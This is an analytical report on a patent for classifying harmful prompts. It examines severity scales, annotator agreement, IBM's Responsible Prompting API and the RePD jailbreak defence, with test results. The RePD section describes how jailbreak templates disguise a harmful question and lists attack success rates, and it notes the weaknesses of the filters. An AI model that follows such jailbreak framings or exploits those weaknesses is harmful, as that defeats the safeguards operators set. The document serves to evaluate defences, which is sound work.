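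When the negation is inside the gap, as in "a guard who refuses to rob a bank", the system can choose the right template, but the harm classifier must then detect the word "refuses". If the classifier uses the same embeddings, it may score this story nearly the same as one about a guard who agrees.

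## What it means to give the variable part a harm level

In the IBM method, each level of harm leads to a different adjustment, so assigning the wrong level can lead to the wrong adjustment even when the text is harmful. Claim 1 doesn't list any levels, but two developers have published scales for grading whole texts.

### Two scales in current use

Azure AI Content Safety, a Microsoft moderation service, grades each text separately for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. The grades are safe, low, medium and high, which the service returns as 0, 2, 4 and 6. The definitions for violence are roughly as follows.

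| Grade | Texts that get this grade for violence |
|---|---|
| Safe | Violent words in harmless, educational or news contexts, such as "You are the bomb!" |
| Low | Violent scenes in fiction that don't glorify violence, and personal experiences of it |
| Medium | Threats, bullying, moderately graphic descriptions, and requests for advice on committing a violent act |
| High | Terrorist propaganda and plans for attacks on people |

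The operator chooses the lowest grade at which the filter acts. A threshold of low flags everything graded low or higher, so it is the strictest setting, although Microsoft labels it the least restrictive. Microsoft's *Transparency Note* suggests a lower threshold for children's games than for adults'.

The note describes the grade as the severity of *displaying* a text. This suits a social media post, but the harm of a prompt comes mostly from the answer. In *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026) had people use Azure's scale to grade 1,250 prompts and the answers from GPT-4 and GPT-5.1. The answer got a lower grade than the prompt for 763 of the 854 harmful prompts, and 32 of the 141 harmful answers came from prompts graded safe. De Santana and colleagues define harmful prompting by its result, so a classifier trained on grades like Azure's would learn something different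 from their definition.

Qwen3Guard, a family of guard models from the developers of the Qwen language models, classifies texts as safe, controversial or unsafe. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) defines safe and unsafe texts as those generally considered so in most situations, and controversial texts as those whose harmfulness may depend on context or be subject to disagreement across applications. The operator treats controversial texts as unsafe in strict mode and as safe in loose mode.

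A text can be controversial because people disagree about whether it is very dangerous or completely innocent, so "controversial" doesn't mean "moderately harmful". A system that adjusts requests according to their harm level might soften the wording of a mildly harmful request, but for a disputed one it would make more sense to ask the user what she wants.

The two scales also cover different subjects. Qwen3Guard has a category for non-violent crimes, including stealing. Azure's four categories don't include theft, so a plan to rob a bank would have to count as violence to get a grade above safe.

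### How a classifier learns the levels

During training, the developer adjusts the classifier until it reproduces most of the labels on the example texts. For a new text, the classifier typically estimates a probability for each level. Suppose it gives "robbing a bank" a 40% probability of being safe, 25% of low harm, 20% of medium and 15% of high. A system that picks the most probable level would treat the text as safe and not flag the prompt, while one that adds the probabilities of the three harmful levels would get 60% and flag it. Claim 1 doesn't specify either rule.

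Labelers also need to know whether to read the variable part alone or the whole prompt. A labeler who sees only "robbing a bank" has to imagine the rest of the prompt, while one who reads whole prompts will label the phrase harmful in some and harmless in others, so the classifier will receive contradictory examples of the same text.

Developers handle borderline texts in several ways. Hu and colleagues had two annotators grade 571 of the prompts independently, then brought in two more reviewers to help settle disagreements. One of the original annotators graded the other 679 alone, following the guidance from those discussions.

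In Hu and colleagues' work, a borderline text gets an ordinary grade. In *Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues, 2026), annotators could record their doubt by choosing from "completely safe", "uncertain safe", "uncertain harmful" and "completely harmful". The researchers then merged these four labels into two for training.

Qwen's developers used models to do most of the labelling. Several Qwen models voted on each text, and controversial examples were scarce, so the developers created more:

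1. They divided the training data into two halves.
2. On one half, they trained a strict model and a loose model by changing the proportions of safe and unsafe examples.
3. They ran both models on the other half and labelled a text controversial when the models disagreed.
4. They swapped the halves and repeated the process.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* contradicts itself about step 2. It says that extra safe examples make a model more permissive, but then describes the strict model as the one trained with extra safe examples. Whichever statement is correct, the method finds texts near the models' own boundary between safe and unsafe. These may not be the texts people disagree about, because both models learned from the same labels and can make the same mistakes.

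### Agreement on the middle grades

People agree less about how harmful a text is than about whether it is harmful. Four annotators rated prompts for *DisaBench* (2026), a test of how language models treat disability. Their agreement was 0.63 on harmfulness and between 0.43 and 0.56 on measures of severity, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. One annotator's median harm rating was 2 and another's was 4, yet they ranked the categories of harm in almost the same order. This is a difficulty for a system that links each harm level to an adjustment, because people who agree that one text is worse than another may still disagree about the level of each.

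Annotators can disagree even when there are only two labels. Ferrao and colleagues chose 1,275 prompts that were hard for a group of classifiers to label. On the prompts with more than one annotator, most disagreements were between neighbouring levels on a four-level scale, but agreement was still only 0.55 on a similar chance-corrected scale after the researchers merged the four levels into two. The new labels matched the source collection's original labels for 72% of the prompts. Agreement would probably be higher on ordinary prompts.

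Hu and colleagues also tested how well a model can assign Azure's grades. They gave GPT-5 the public definitions and compared its grades for the 1,250 prompts with the human ones. The table shows F1, a score that combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Category | Safe | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Sexual | 0.99 | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.88 |
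| Violence | 0.93 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| Self-harm | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.91 |

The low and medium grades have the worst scores in every category. Safe scores better partly because most prompts are safe in any one category, but high is also rare and still scores better than low and medium. For example, GPT-5 graded about 155 prompts as medium violence, and people agreed on only 57 of them. When Hu and colleagues merged the three harmful grades into one, GPT-5 had a precision of 82% and a recall of 92%.

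These results are for GPT-5, and Azure's own classifier may do better or worse. Microsoft gives no general accuracy figure for it because performance depends on the customer's data. The annotators also wrote the test prompts to fit particular grades, which probably makes them easier to grade than real prompts.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* compares versions of one model with and without the middle, "controversial" tier, but doesn't give a separate accuracy for that tier. On ToxicChat, a test set with permissive labels, the model's F1 was 71.1 out of 100 without the tier and 80.9 with it in loose mode. On Aegis, which has stricter labels, F1 rose from 86.1 to 90.9 in strict mode but fell to 75.3 in loose mode. The tier is therefore useful if the operator knows which policy she wants. These comparisons somewhat overstate how useful it is in practice, because the developers could see which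 mode scored higher on each test.

### Does the variable part have its own level of harm?

All of these scales and tests apply to whole texts. A classifier that grades only the variable part depends on a further assumption, that the same words are equally harmful in every template. Consider these two prompts:

- "Write a short story about **robbing a bank** for children"
- "Give me a step-by-step plan for **robbing a bank**"

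The classifier receives the same three words from both, so it must give both the same label. Suppose that 100 prompts contain this variable part, and that 70 of them are harmless and 30 harmful. If the classifier always labels it harmless, it makes 30 errors. If it always labels it harmful, it makes 70. A classifier that chose "harmless" at random with probability *p* would make, on average,

30*p* + 70(1 − *p*) = 70 − 40*p*

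errors. Since *p* can't be more than 1, this is never below 30. The classifier is therefore wrong on at least 30% of these prompts, however large it is and however much training data it has, because the information it needs is in the fixed part.

For a whole stream of prompts, let P(*v*) be the share with variable part *v*, and h(*v*) the share of those that are harmful. The lowest possible error rate is

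Σ P(*v*) × min(h(*v*), 1 − h(*v*)),

summed over all variable parts. If variable parts like "robbing a bank" make up 10% of prompts, and all the others are either always harmless or always harmful, the minimum is 0.1 × 0.3, or 3%. An operator could estimate the figure for her own service by having people label a sample of whole prompts and then grouping the prompts by variable part.

Adding harm levels can make this worse. Suppose that a variable part is safe in 30% of its prompts, moderately harmful in 40% and highly harmful in 30%. A yes-or-no classifier can label it harmful and be wrong 30% of the time. With three levels, the most accurate label is "moderate", which is wrong 60% of the time.

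The label with the fewest errors may also be the wrong one to use. Labelling "robbing a bank" harmless would let through all 30 harmful prompts. If the operator thinks missing a harmful prompt is more than about 2.3 times (70/30) as bad as altering a harmless one, she should label the phrase harmful. She would then alter all 70 harmless prompts, including the children's stories.

Azure's own definitions conflict with the assumption. Under them, a violent scene in fiction is low and a request for advice on a violent act is medium. The words that separate the two are often in the fixed part, such as "write a story" or "give me a plan". A policy in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) likewise assigns low severity to neutral information about a conspiracy theory and high severity to content that promotes the theory.

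*MME-Safety* (2026), a set of test prompts that combine text and images, makes an assumption that sounds similar to the patent's. It scores harm from 0 to 10 and gives the same score to different presentations of the same intent. This assumption is more plausible than the patent's because an intent belongs to a whole request. The phrase "robbing a bank" alone doesn't indicate whether the user intends to rob one or to entertain her children.

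### Harmless words in a harmful template

The reverse problem arises when the fixed part is harmful, as in the earlier example of a phishing email to "my neighbour". Suppose a service receives 1,000 prompts whose variable part is a person's name. The template is "Write a birthday message to [name]" in 990 of them and "Write a message humiliating [name]" in the other 10. A classifier that receives only the names will learn to label them harmless. It will be right 99% of the time and catch none of the harmful prompts.

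Adjusting the variable part doesn't help here either, because the model still receives a request to humiliate someone if the system replaces one name with another. An operator who reviews the store could give such templates their own harm level, although claim 1 doesn't provide for this.

Sometimes neither the template nor the variable part is harmful alone. "How do I get into [place] without a key?" is a reasonable question from someone locked out of her own home, and "my ex-husband's flat" is a harmless phrase, but together they suggest a break-in. If the two were graded separately, both would get a low harm level, so the classifier would have to assess the combination.

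The assumption works best when the gap holds a complete text, as in a translation template. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) studies this case using material such as targeted harassment and graphic violence. The researchers chose content they considered too severe for even an educational setting to justify. A classifier could grade such text without the template, but a moderator who wants a threat translated before reporting it would still have a legitimate reason to submit it.

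### Giving the classifier the template

The obvious solution is to give the classifier the template too, which the phrase "using the selected prompt template" in claim 1 may allow. The classifier could then receive "Give me a step-by-step plan for [robbing a bank]", with brackets around the variable part, and the 30% minimum would no longer apply.

But this input is the whole prompt with two brackets added, and an ordinary guard model can classify the whole prompt without a template store. The brackets do mark the words the user chose, which are the words the system would remove or replace if it adjusted the prompt. To test whether the brackets also improve the harm grade, a developer could train the same classifier with and without them.

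Another option is to give the classifier the template's ID number instead of its wording. The classifier could then learn that "robbing a bank" is harmless in template 12 and harmful in template 40. However, it would need examples from each template, and 500 templates with 2,000 common variable parts make a million combinations. It would also have no information about a newly added template.

Results from Ferrao and colleagues suggest that classifiers benefit from interpreting the whole request. They trained one version of a model to give only a harm label, and another to describe the user's goal in a sentence before giving the label. The second version did clearly better. A description of the goal can distinguish a bedtime story from a robbery plan, but extracting the variable part discards that difference.

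### What to do with a harmful variable part

When the classifier finds a harmful variable part, the operator has several options. The table shows each one applied to the request "Give me a step-by-step plan for robbing a bank".

| Adjustment | What the model receives | Effect on the user's meaning | Does the user know? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove | "Give me a step-by-step plan for" | The subject is gone, so the model has to guess or ask | Not unless the answer makes it obvious |
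| Replace | "Give me a step-by-step plan for opening a bank account" | The model answers a different question | Not unless the answer makes it obvious |
| Warn | The original prompt, if the user continues | None, unless the user changes it | Yes |
| Refuse | Nothing | The request goes unanswered | Yes, but perhaps not the reason |

The patent names only removal and replacement. Claim 1 requires the model to produce content from an adjusted prompt, so it does not cover refusal, or a warning that leaves the prompt unchanged. An operator could still add a notice to a removal or replacement.

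Replacing the variable part without telling the user can be worse than not answering. Suppose a parent asks, "How much [painkiller] is dangerous for a toddler?" and the system, treating the question as a possible poisoning, changes "painkiller" to "vitamin C". If the answer is only a number, the parent may think it applies to the painkiller.

Replacement does less damage when the user has left most of the details open. In *Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators*, Peinl (2025) had a language model rewrite image prompts to produce more varied pictures of people. This worked well for vague requests, but the results sometimes departed from the user's intent when the original prompt was elaborate. Users who see only the picture may also have trouble telling which details the system added. In an example from Brookings, a US research organisation, an image tool's machine-written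 internal prompt specified crystal chandeliers, marble floors and a live classical ensemble.

When a prompt asked how to write an article about carrying out a mass shooting, GPT-4 replied only that it couldn't help. Hu and colleagues gave this reply the lowest score for relevance. They thought a better refusal would identify the topic, decline the harmful framing and offer an alternative, such as advice on responsible news coverage.

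An operator could warn at the low level, replace the variable part at medium and refuse at high. Grading is weak at the middle levels, so this rule would cause mistakes. With GPT-5 as the grader, the rule would replace the variable part in all 155 or so prompts that GPT-5 graded as medium violence, including the 98 that people graded differently. Microsoft advises operators to explain to users why the system flags their content, and to have people review cases where a user thinks the system is wrong. Users can ask for a review only if they know that the system changed their prompt.

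### A test of warnings

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Coaching for Inclusiveness*, tested a tool that warns users and suggests new wording before an image generator runs. The tool addresses stereotypes rather than dangerous requests, but the study usefully tests how people react when a system comments on their prompts. The researchers randomly assigned 344 participants to coaching on inclusiveness, coaching on adding detail, or no coaching, and asked them to generate an image of any character.

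According to Penn State's *Prompt coaching tool raises user awareness of bias in generative AI systems* (2026), a prompt coaching tool responded to a request for beautiful girls in a forest by explaining that the wording defined female beauty by appearance, and suggested "enchanting individuals in a forest" instead. Participants who received this coaching reported more awareness of bias in AI systems than those with no coaching, and more confidence in writing effective prompts than either of the other two groups. These results are self-reported, so they don't show that participants wrote better prompts afterwards.

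Both kinds of coaching frustrated participants more than no coaching did. Since advice on adding detail also had this effect, some of the frustration probably came from the interruption. But participants also objected to the content. Some resented what they called "a slap on the wrist", and some complained that the tool warned them about bias and then produced biased images. The tool also issued a warning about a request for "a cute toad".

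Penn State doesn't explain what triggered the toad warning. "Cute" might deserve a comment in a prompt about women, so the tool may have reacted to the word without sufficiently considering what it described. The researchers suggest tailoring the warnings more closely to each prompt and letting users turn the tool off.

The participant who asked for a toad could ignore the warning and still get a picture of one. Under claim 1, she might have received a picture of something else without knowing why. But someone who really wants a plan for robbing a bank can ignore the warning just as easily.

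## IBM's sentence-matching system and its measured accuracy

IBM has released the Responsible Prompting API, an open-source service that other programs can call to check a prompt for harmful sentences while the user is still writing it. Three of the patent's six inventors, Vagner Figueredo de Santana, Sara Berger and Tianyu Su, co-wrote the papers about it.

The API doesn't carry out the patented method. It compares whole sentences with stored sentences, without separating a fixed part from a variable part. It names the kind of harm, such as "falsification and misinformation", but doesn't grade its severity. It changes the prompt only if the user accepts a suggestion, whereas claim 1 of the patent requires automatic adjustment. Its test results are still relevant because both systems match new text against stored text and depend on a similarity threshold.

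### The stored sentences

*A Framework for Lightweight Responsible Prompting Recommendation* (Machado, Berger and colleagues, 2025) describes a store of 2,047 sentences, divided into a positive block of sentences that a user might add to a prompt and a negative block of sentences that a user should avoid. Each block consists of clusters, one for each value or harm.

The negative sentences come from two public collections, Jailbreak Chat and IBM's AttaQ. The researchers kept only single-sentence entries that they could clearly call harmful without more context. Many jailbreaks run to several paragraphs, so the single-sentence rule excludes a lot of typical jailbreak wording.

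For the positive block, the researchers interviewed 10 IT professionals about their values, then used a language model to help write enough sentences to balance the negative ones. They also reworded or moved sentences until the two blocks had clearly different embeddings. Users' prompts aren't edited this way, so they are probably harder to sort than the stored sentences.

### How the API flags a sentence

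The API checks a prompt for harmful sentences as follows:

1. It splits the prompt into sentences.
2. It computes an embedding of 384 numbers for each sentence with all-MiniLM-L6-v2, the small model called MiniLM above.
3. It compares each embedding with the centre of every negative cluster, meaning the average of the cluster's embeddings. It skips the cluster unless the cosine similarity is above 0.3.
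4. In the remaining clusters, it compares the embedding with each stored sentence and keeps those with a similarity above 0.5.
5. It ranks the matches and returns up to five.

Step 3 saves time but can lose a match. Suppose that a cluster has 20 sentences with an average similarity of 0.2 to each other. A new sentence has a similarity of 0.55 to one of them and 0.1 to the other 19. Since MiniLM's embeddings have a length of 1, the new sentence's similarity to the centre is its average similarity to the 20 sentences divided by the length of the centre:

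- Average similarity: (0.55 + 19 × 0.1) / 20 = 0.1225
- Length of the centre: √((1 + 19 × 0.2) / 20) = 0.49
- Similarity to the centre: 0.1225 / 0.49 = 0.25

The API would skip this cluster even though the score of 0.55 is high enough for step 4. This happens more easily with more varied clusters.

The thresholds depend on the embedding model. Santana, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Recommend More Responsible Prompts?*, looked for suitable thresholds for five models. They found 0.296 and 0.479 for MiniLM, close to the defaults of 0.3 and 0.5, and 0.821 and 0.862 for multilingual-e5-large. They preferred thresholds that filtered out outliers and gave a varied number of recommendations per prompt. Neither criterion measures whether the API catches harmful sentences, so a different pair of thresholds might catch more.

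Working with whole sentences also makes the edits coarse. One test prompt asks for ways to increase clients' trust in a product, "even if they are sneaky, illegal, or borderline unethical". The API correctly flagged the sentence, but deleting it would also remove the task, leaving only a persona and a sales target. A language model in the same test recommended removing only the words about sneaky and illegal methods, which would leave a usable request.

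Deleting a sentence can hide a harmful purpose. Suppose someone writes, "I want to poison my neighbour's dog. Which foods are toxic to dogs?" If the API flags only the first sentence and the user deletes it, the language model receives an innocent-looking question that it will probably answer. Machado and colleagues acknowledge the related risk that people could use the system to learn how to manipulate prompts.

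The API suggests additions in a similar way, but compares only the last sentence of the prompt with the positive clusters. It recommends stored sentences with a similarity between 0.3 and 0.6. The upper limit is there to avoid suggesting something the prompt already includes.

In an example from the project's documentation, AI Alliance's *Responsible prompting API*, a user asks how to make a data science project more inclusive. The upper limit is set to 0.5, and all five suggestions score between 0.478 and 0.494. They include telling the model to be inclusive of people with non-traditional backgrounds, which fits the request, and requesting techniques to handle missing data, which has little to do with it.

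### Choosing a similarity metric

Machado and colleagues ran the API on 40 prompts with five ways of comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers. L1 distance adds up the absolute differences between corresponding numbers in two embeddings, and L2 is the straight-line distance between the embeddings. Spearman and Kendall correlation compare how the numbers in each embedding rank by size.

| Metric | Additions suggested | Removals suggested | Total time (seconds) |
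|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 72 | 9 | 35.35 |
| L1 distance | 171 | 17 | 31.79 |
| L2 distance | 125 | 8 | 34.04 |
| Spearman correlation | 124 | 17 | 43.73 |
| Kendall correlation | 125 | 17 | 35.27 |

The researchers chose cosine similarity because the distance metrics gave too many recommendations and the correlation metrics took longer. But Kendall correlation took no longer than cosine similarity, and L2 distance suggested fewer removals. On the prompts where the results for cosine similarity and L2 differed, L2's suggested additions also did better on all three of the researchers' quality criteria. For example, they reflected the prompt's task seven times, compared with four for cosine similarity.

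The counts also don't show which metric is more accurate. The extra removals under L1, Spearman and Kendall could be harmful sentences that cosine similarity missed, or false alarms. The thresholds complicate the comparison further. For two embeddings of length 1,

(L2 distance)² = 2 − 2 × cosine similarity,

so both metrics rank the stored sentences in the same order. A suitable cutoff for each would select the same sentences in step 4, although the results could still differ in step 3 because a cluster's centre usually has a length below 1. Machado and colleagues describe a global threshold and don't report adjusting it for each metric.

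Cosine similarity took about 0.9 seconds per prompt in this test. Santana and colleagues report 0.055 seconds per request with the same embedding model, presumably on a different setup. Both times are within the one-second limit that the developers set to avoid interrupting the user's writing.

### The test on 40 prompts

Researchers who knew the stored sentences but hadn't worked directly on the API wrote the 40 test prompts. Each prompt begins with one of five personas, such as a security engineer with 20 years of experience, and goes on to a task. There are ten prompts for each of four kinds of difficulty:

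- **Ambiguity.** Five prompts give a reason for the request and five leave it out. One asks for code to predict which loan applicants will default "so we can study the kinds of biases that might need to be mitigated", and its partner asks only for the code.
- **Reused wording.** Five prompts have little overlap with the stored sentences. The other five reuse their wording for a different topic or an opposite purpose. For example, a stored sentence asks which neglected stakeholders to include in a meeting, and a test prompt asks which ones to exclude.
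- **Obvious cases.** Five prompts are meant to be clearly positive and five clearly negative. One of the negative prompts asks how to steal a client's weapons blueprints undetected.
- **Coverage.** Five prompts are on topics related to the stored sentences. Five are on unfamiliar ones, such as a particular galaxy or a rare disease.

Two researchers and a PhD candidate independently judged each recommendation. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.77 on removals and 0.51 on additions. They then discussed all 40 prompts in two one-hour sessions and settled the remaining disagreements by majority vote. All three worked on the project, which Machado and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

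Machado and colleagues report precision and recall, while Santana and colleagues report accuracy and F1 for the same test. Together these give the number of prompts behind the scores. The API's accuracy on removals was 0.85, so it was right on 34 of the 40 prompts and wrong on 6. Its F1 was 0.5, and F1 can also be written as

F1 = 2 × correct flags / (2 × correct flags + errors).

Precision was 1, so all six errors were harmful prompts that the API missed. With six misses, the number of correct flags must be three, so nine prompts needed a removal. The same calculation works for additions.

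| | Removals | Additions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendation | 3 | 13 |
| Wrong recommendation | 0 | 4 |
| No recommendation, but the prompt needed one | 6 | 14 |
| No recommendation, and the prompt needed none | 31 | 9 |
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Recall | 0.33 | 0.48 |

A program that never recommended a removal would have been right on 31 of the 40 prompts, an accuracy of 0.775. The API's accuracy was 0.85, which means it was right on only three more prompts.

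The researchers repeated the test with compressed embeddings, which store each number in 8 bits to save memory and processing time. Recall on removals fell from three of the nine to two, or 0.22. For additions, precision rose to 0.81 and recall fell to 0.46. Machado and colleagues conclude that compression made no significant difference, but a statistical test could not detect a change as small as three to two. Compression also saves little memory here. If the original numbers use 32 bits each, it reduces the embeddings for all 2,047 sentences from about 3.1 megabytes to 0.8.

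### A disputed flag

One of the three correct flags is doubtful. A test prompt was a request for Python code to identify fake emails and websites "so I can prevent phishing". With the original embeddings, the API flagged this as "falsification and misinformation". Machado and colleagues write that the flag could count as a false positive, because the prompt shows no sign of harmful intent, or as a true positive, because a criminal could pose as a security engineer to learn about phishing.

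They must have counted it as a true positive, or precision would be below 1. Santana and colleagues also use it as an example of a correct removal when training other models. This is questionable, since by the same reasoning the API should flag almost any request for help with computer security.

If the API's flag on the phishing prompt counts as an error, the API caught two of the eight prompts that needed a removal. Its precision falls from 1 to 0.67 and its recall from 0.33 to 0.25. The compressed version didn't flag that prompt, so it would have a precision of 1 and the same recall of 0.25. Which version looks better therefore depends on how that one prompt is judged.

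The phishing prompt belongs to the group with reused wording, so at most two of the three correct flags can be for the five clearly negative prompts. One of those five looks harmless, since it asks for criteria for choosing advertising images. The API missed at least two of the other four, and subtle wording can't explain these misses, because the four prompts ask about stealing blueprints, fooling people with fake company guidelines, using illegal sales methods and accepting invented citations.

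### What nine harmful prompts can show

Three out of nine is a recall of 33%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 70%. The test is good evidence that the API misses some harmful prompts of this kind, but the sample is too small to estimate the proportion precisely.

The perfect precision is even less certain, because it depends on only three flags. If half of the API's flags were wrong in the long run, all three would still be right one time in eight (0.5³ = 0.125).

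The API also gave no false alarms on the 31 prompts that needed no removal. If its true false positive rate were 9%, it would still have about a 5% chance of this result (0.91³¹ ≈ 0.05), so the test can't confidently rule out rates slightly below 9%. If a service received 10,000 prompts, 100 of them harmful, a 9% rate would produce 891 false alarms. At 33% recall, the API would catch 33 of the harmful prompts, and only about 4% of its flags would be correct.

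These calculations treat the 40 prompts as a random sample of some larger set, but the researchers designed them to be difficult and used each persona's opening sentence in eight prompts. The API could do better or worse on ordinary traffic. The published scores also combine the four kinds of difficulty, so they don't show how often reused wording with an opposite meaning caused the API to make errors.

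### Comparison with language models

Santana and colleagues gave the same 40 prompts to three ordinary language models and to two that they had fine-tuned (trained further) for this task. They instructed the models to suggest up to five additions and identify any harmful sentences. Readers can calculate the last two columns below from the published accuracy and F1 scores.

| System | F1, additions | F1, removals | Harmful prompts correctly flagged | Errors on removals |
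|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Prompting API | 0.591 | 0.500 | 3 | 6 |
| Granite 13B | 0.655 | 0.100 | 1 | 18 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.261 | 0.182 | 1 | 9 |
| Merlinite 7B | 0.311 | 0.000 | 0 | 7 |
| Merlinite 7B, fine-tuned | 0.933 | 0.000 | 0 | 9 |
| Granite 7B, fine-tuned | 0.933 | 0.160 | 2 | 21 |

(The scores for the ordinary Merlinite model fit a total of 38 prompts, not 40.)

The API has the best F1 for removals, but it correctly flagged only one more prompt than the fine-tuned Granite model. Most of its advantage comes from making 6 errors, compared with Granite's 21.

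Santana and colleagues built the training data for the fine-tuned models partly from the test prompts. They wrote 62 examples, using recommendations they had already judged correct, and a program expanded these into 1,700 pairs of questions and answers. The examples include the loan prompt and the phishing prompt with their expected answers. The models would therefore probably score lower than 0.933 for additions on new prompts. Even with this advantage, the fine-tuned Merlinite model didn't correctly flag any harmful prompts.

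The scoring also favours a model that always suggests something. An addition counts as correct if it is relevant and based on a social value, even if the prompt was fine without it. The scores of both fine-tuned models are consistent with 35 correct additions, five errors and no case of correctly suggesting nothing.

The ordinary models often failed to follow the instruction. Granite 13B sometimes carried out the user's prompt instead of assessing it, and Llama 3 added its own requests for Python code. Llama 3's answers averaged 1,139 words, or nearly five minutes of reading, while the API's averaged 29.

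All five models are small and old by current standards, so the results are weak evidence of what a newer model could do. Santana and colleagues didn't test a guard model, although they name Llama Guard 2 and Granite Guardian as the next systems to compare. These models would be a harder test for the API because their developers trained them specifically to detect harmful text.

### How users responded

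Machado and colleagues watched five research and data scientists edit prompts with the API's suggestions. The participants liked the guidance on how to phrase a prompt, but four felt that following it hadn't improved the language model's answer. They gave the system an average usability score of 68 out of 100.

They also found the additions more useful than the removals. "People don't like to be told when they are doing something wrong," one said. This is consistent with the frustration with prompt coaching that Chen and colleagues found.

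Another participant accepted a sentence that the API had recommended under "trust", and the API then recommended removing it under "opaqueness", which the participant thought was wrong. This was a clear false alarm on a sentence that the developers had put in the positive block, so the perfect precision on the 40 prompts doesn't extend to ordinary use.

In *Responsible Prompting Recommendation*, Santana, Berger and colleagues (2025) report on a larger project with 10 interviews and 20 user sessions, all with IT professionals. They conclude that the recommendations could help beginners and make users more aware of responsible practices. They also advise keeping suggestions close to the user's text and covering a variety of values. These findings concern users' experience of the tool and don't establish how many harmful prompts it would stop.

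### Later versions

In September 2025 the developers presented a version for conversations with several messages. Santana, Aravindan and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible Prompting Recommendation in Multi-Turn Interaction with LLMs*, describe a store of more than 2,500 sentences and a diagram that shows users how close their sentences are to the recommended ones. They report no accuracy figures and no study with participants.

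They also don't describe a step for combining a new message with earlier ones. If the API checks only the new message, it would handle "now have them rob a bank" as poorly as a filter that ignores earlier messages.

An operator can add sentences to the store without retraining a model by editing a text file and running a script that recomputes the embeddings, which takes about five minutes on a laptop. This makes it easy to respond to a new kind of attack, although each new sentence covers only similar wording. In the AI Alliance documentation, the developers' to-do list includes adding newer attack sentences, using matching methods beyond similarity of meaning, and reducing sensitivity to typing errors.

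The listing for IBM's *responsible-prompting-api* shows 25 open issues and dates the last code change to 13 December 2025. In *Craft Responsible Prompts*, a 30-minute online lab from IBM, learners run the API with IBM's Granite embedding models instead of MiniLM.

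## Finding the harmful question inside a known jailbreak template

A template store can hold jailbreak templates as well as the ordinary ones discussed so far, such as a request for an email or a story. In a jailbreak template, the fixed part is adversarial and the variable part is the question the user really wants answered. Grading only the variable part makes more sense here than it did for "my neighbour" or "robbing a bank", because it is usually a complete question.

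*RePD* (Wang, Liu and Xiao, 2025) describes a system of this kind, called retrieval-based prompt decomposition. The system stores 74 templates. Of these, 72 come from the website Jailbreak Chat and leave the question in plain text. The other two change the question's form, for example by translating it.

### How RePD splits a prompt

RePD gives the language model one worked example of a split and asks it to split the user's prompt in the same way:

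1. It computes an embedding of the user's prompt.
2. It finds the stored template whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to that of the prompt.
3. It fills the template's gap with a random question from a separate list, such as "How to hack a website?"
4. It writes a new prompt containing the user's prompt and the worked example, which consists of the filled template and its two parts.
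5. It tells the model to split the user's prompt into a template and a question, restate the question, and then respond, refusing if the response would be harmful.

If a user wraps "How do I hotwire a car?" in role-play wording, a model using RePD should begin its reply by writing out the question without the role-play. This makes a refusal more likely, because models generally refuse plain harmful questions more reliably than disguised ones. RePD has no harm classifier or harm levels. It relies on the model's own training to refuse, so it can't stop a harmful question that the model would answer when asked plainly.

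Matching a jailbreak template is easier than matching most ordinary templates, because the fixed wording is long and the question is short. In the rough word-count model used earlier, a 300-word template with an eight-word question is (300, 8), and its similarity to the empty template is above 0.999.

RePD always uses the nearest template, without a threshold, so even a question about the capital of Peru gets a jailbreak template as its example. But the template is only a demonstration, so the model may still split the prompt correctly even when the match is poor.

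A diagram in the paper shows CLIP, a model for matching images with captions, computing the embeddings. OpenAI's original version of CLIP reads at most 77 tokens (words or pieces of words), and many jailbreak templates are much longer. If RePD uses that version unchanged, only the beginning of a long prompt affects which template it retrieves. Wang and colleagues don't discuss this limit.

### One model or two

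In the basic version of RePD, a single model reads the jailbreak prompt, extracts the question and answers it, so the hostile instructions are still in its input when it writes the answer. A second version, RePD-M, uses one model to extract the question and another to answer it, the same separation that a screen in front of the main model would provide.

The jailbreak wording may still cause the extracting model to answer the question instead of extracting it, much as Granite 13B sometimes followed the prompts that IBM's researchers had asked it to assess.

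Extraction can also remove instructions the user needs. Suppose someone writes, "You are a patient tutor. Explain fractions to a nine-year-old in three sentences." If the first model extracts only "Explain fractions", the second model may write a page for adults. Wang and colleagues counted refusals of harmless questions but didn't compare the quality of the answers.

RePD-M takes 104% longer than RePD on average. This ratio is more believable than the absolute times in the paper's charts, which are all below 50 milliseconds, because a large language model normally needs longer than that to write a full answer.

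### Attack success rates

Wang and colleagues tested RePD on open models from 2023 and 2024, so the results are mostly of historical interest. They took harmful questions from ToxicChat and applied several kinds of jailbreak to them. To score the replies, they first searched for phrases typical of refusals, then had GPT-4 judge the rest. They compared RePD with other defences, including a self-reminder, which is an added instruction to respond responsibly.

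| Protected model | Attack success, self-reminder | Attack success, RePD | Attack success, RePD-M | False positive rate, RePD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B (2023) | 0.97 | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Llama 2 7B (2023) | 0.81 | 0.23 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Llama 2 70B (2023) | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Qwen 2 7B (2024) | 0.64 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Llama 3 8B (2024) | 0.84 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Llama 3 70B (2024) | 0.65 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

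An earlier version of the paper, *RePD* (Wang, Liu and Xiao, 2024), gives lower rates for Vicuna 7B: 0.92 with a self-reminder, 0.26 with RePD and 0.06 with RePD-M. The published version doesn't explain the change. The defences rank in the same order in both versions.

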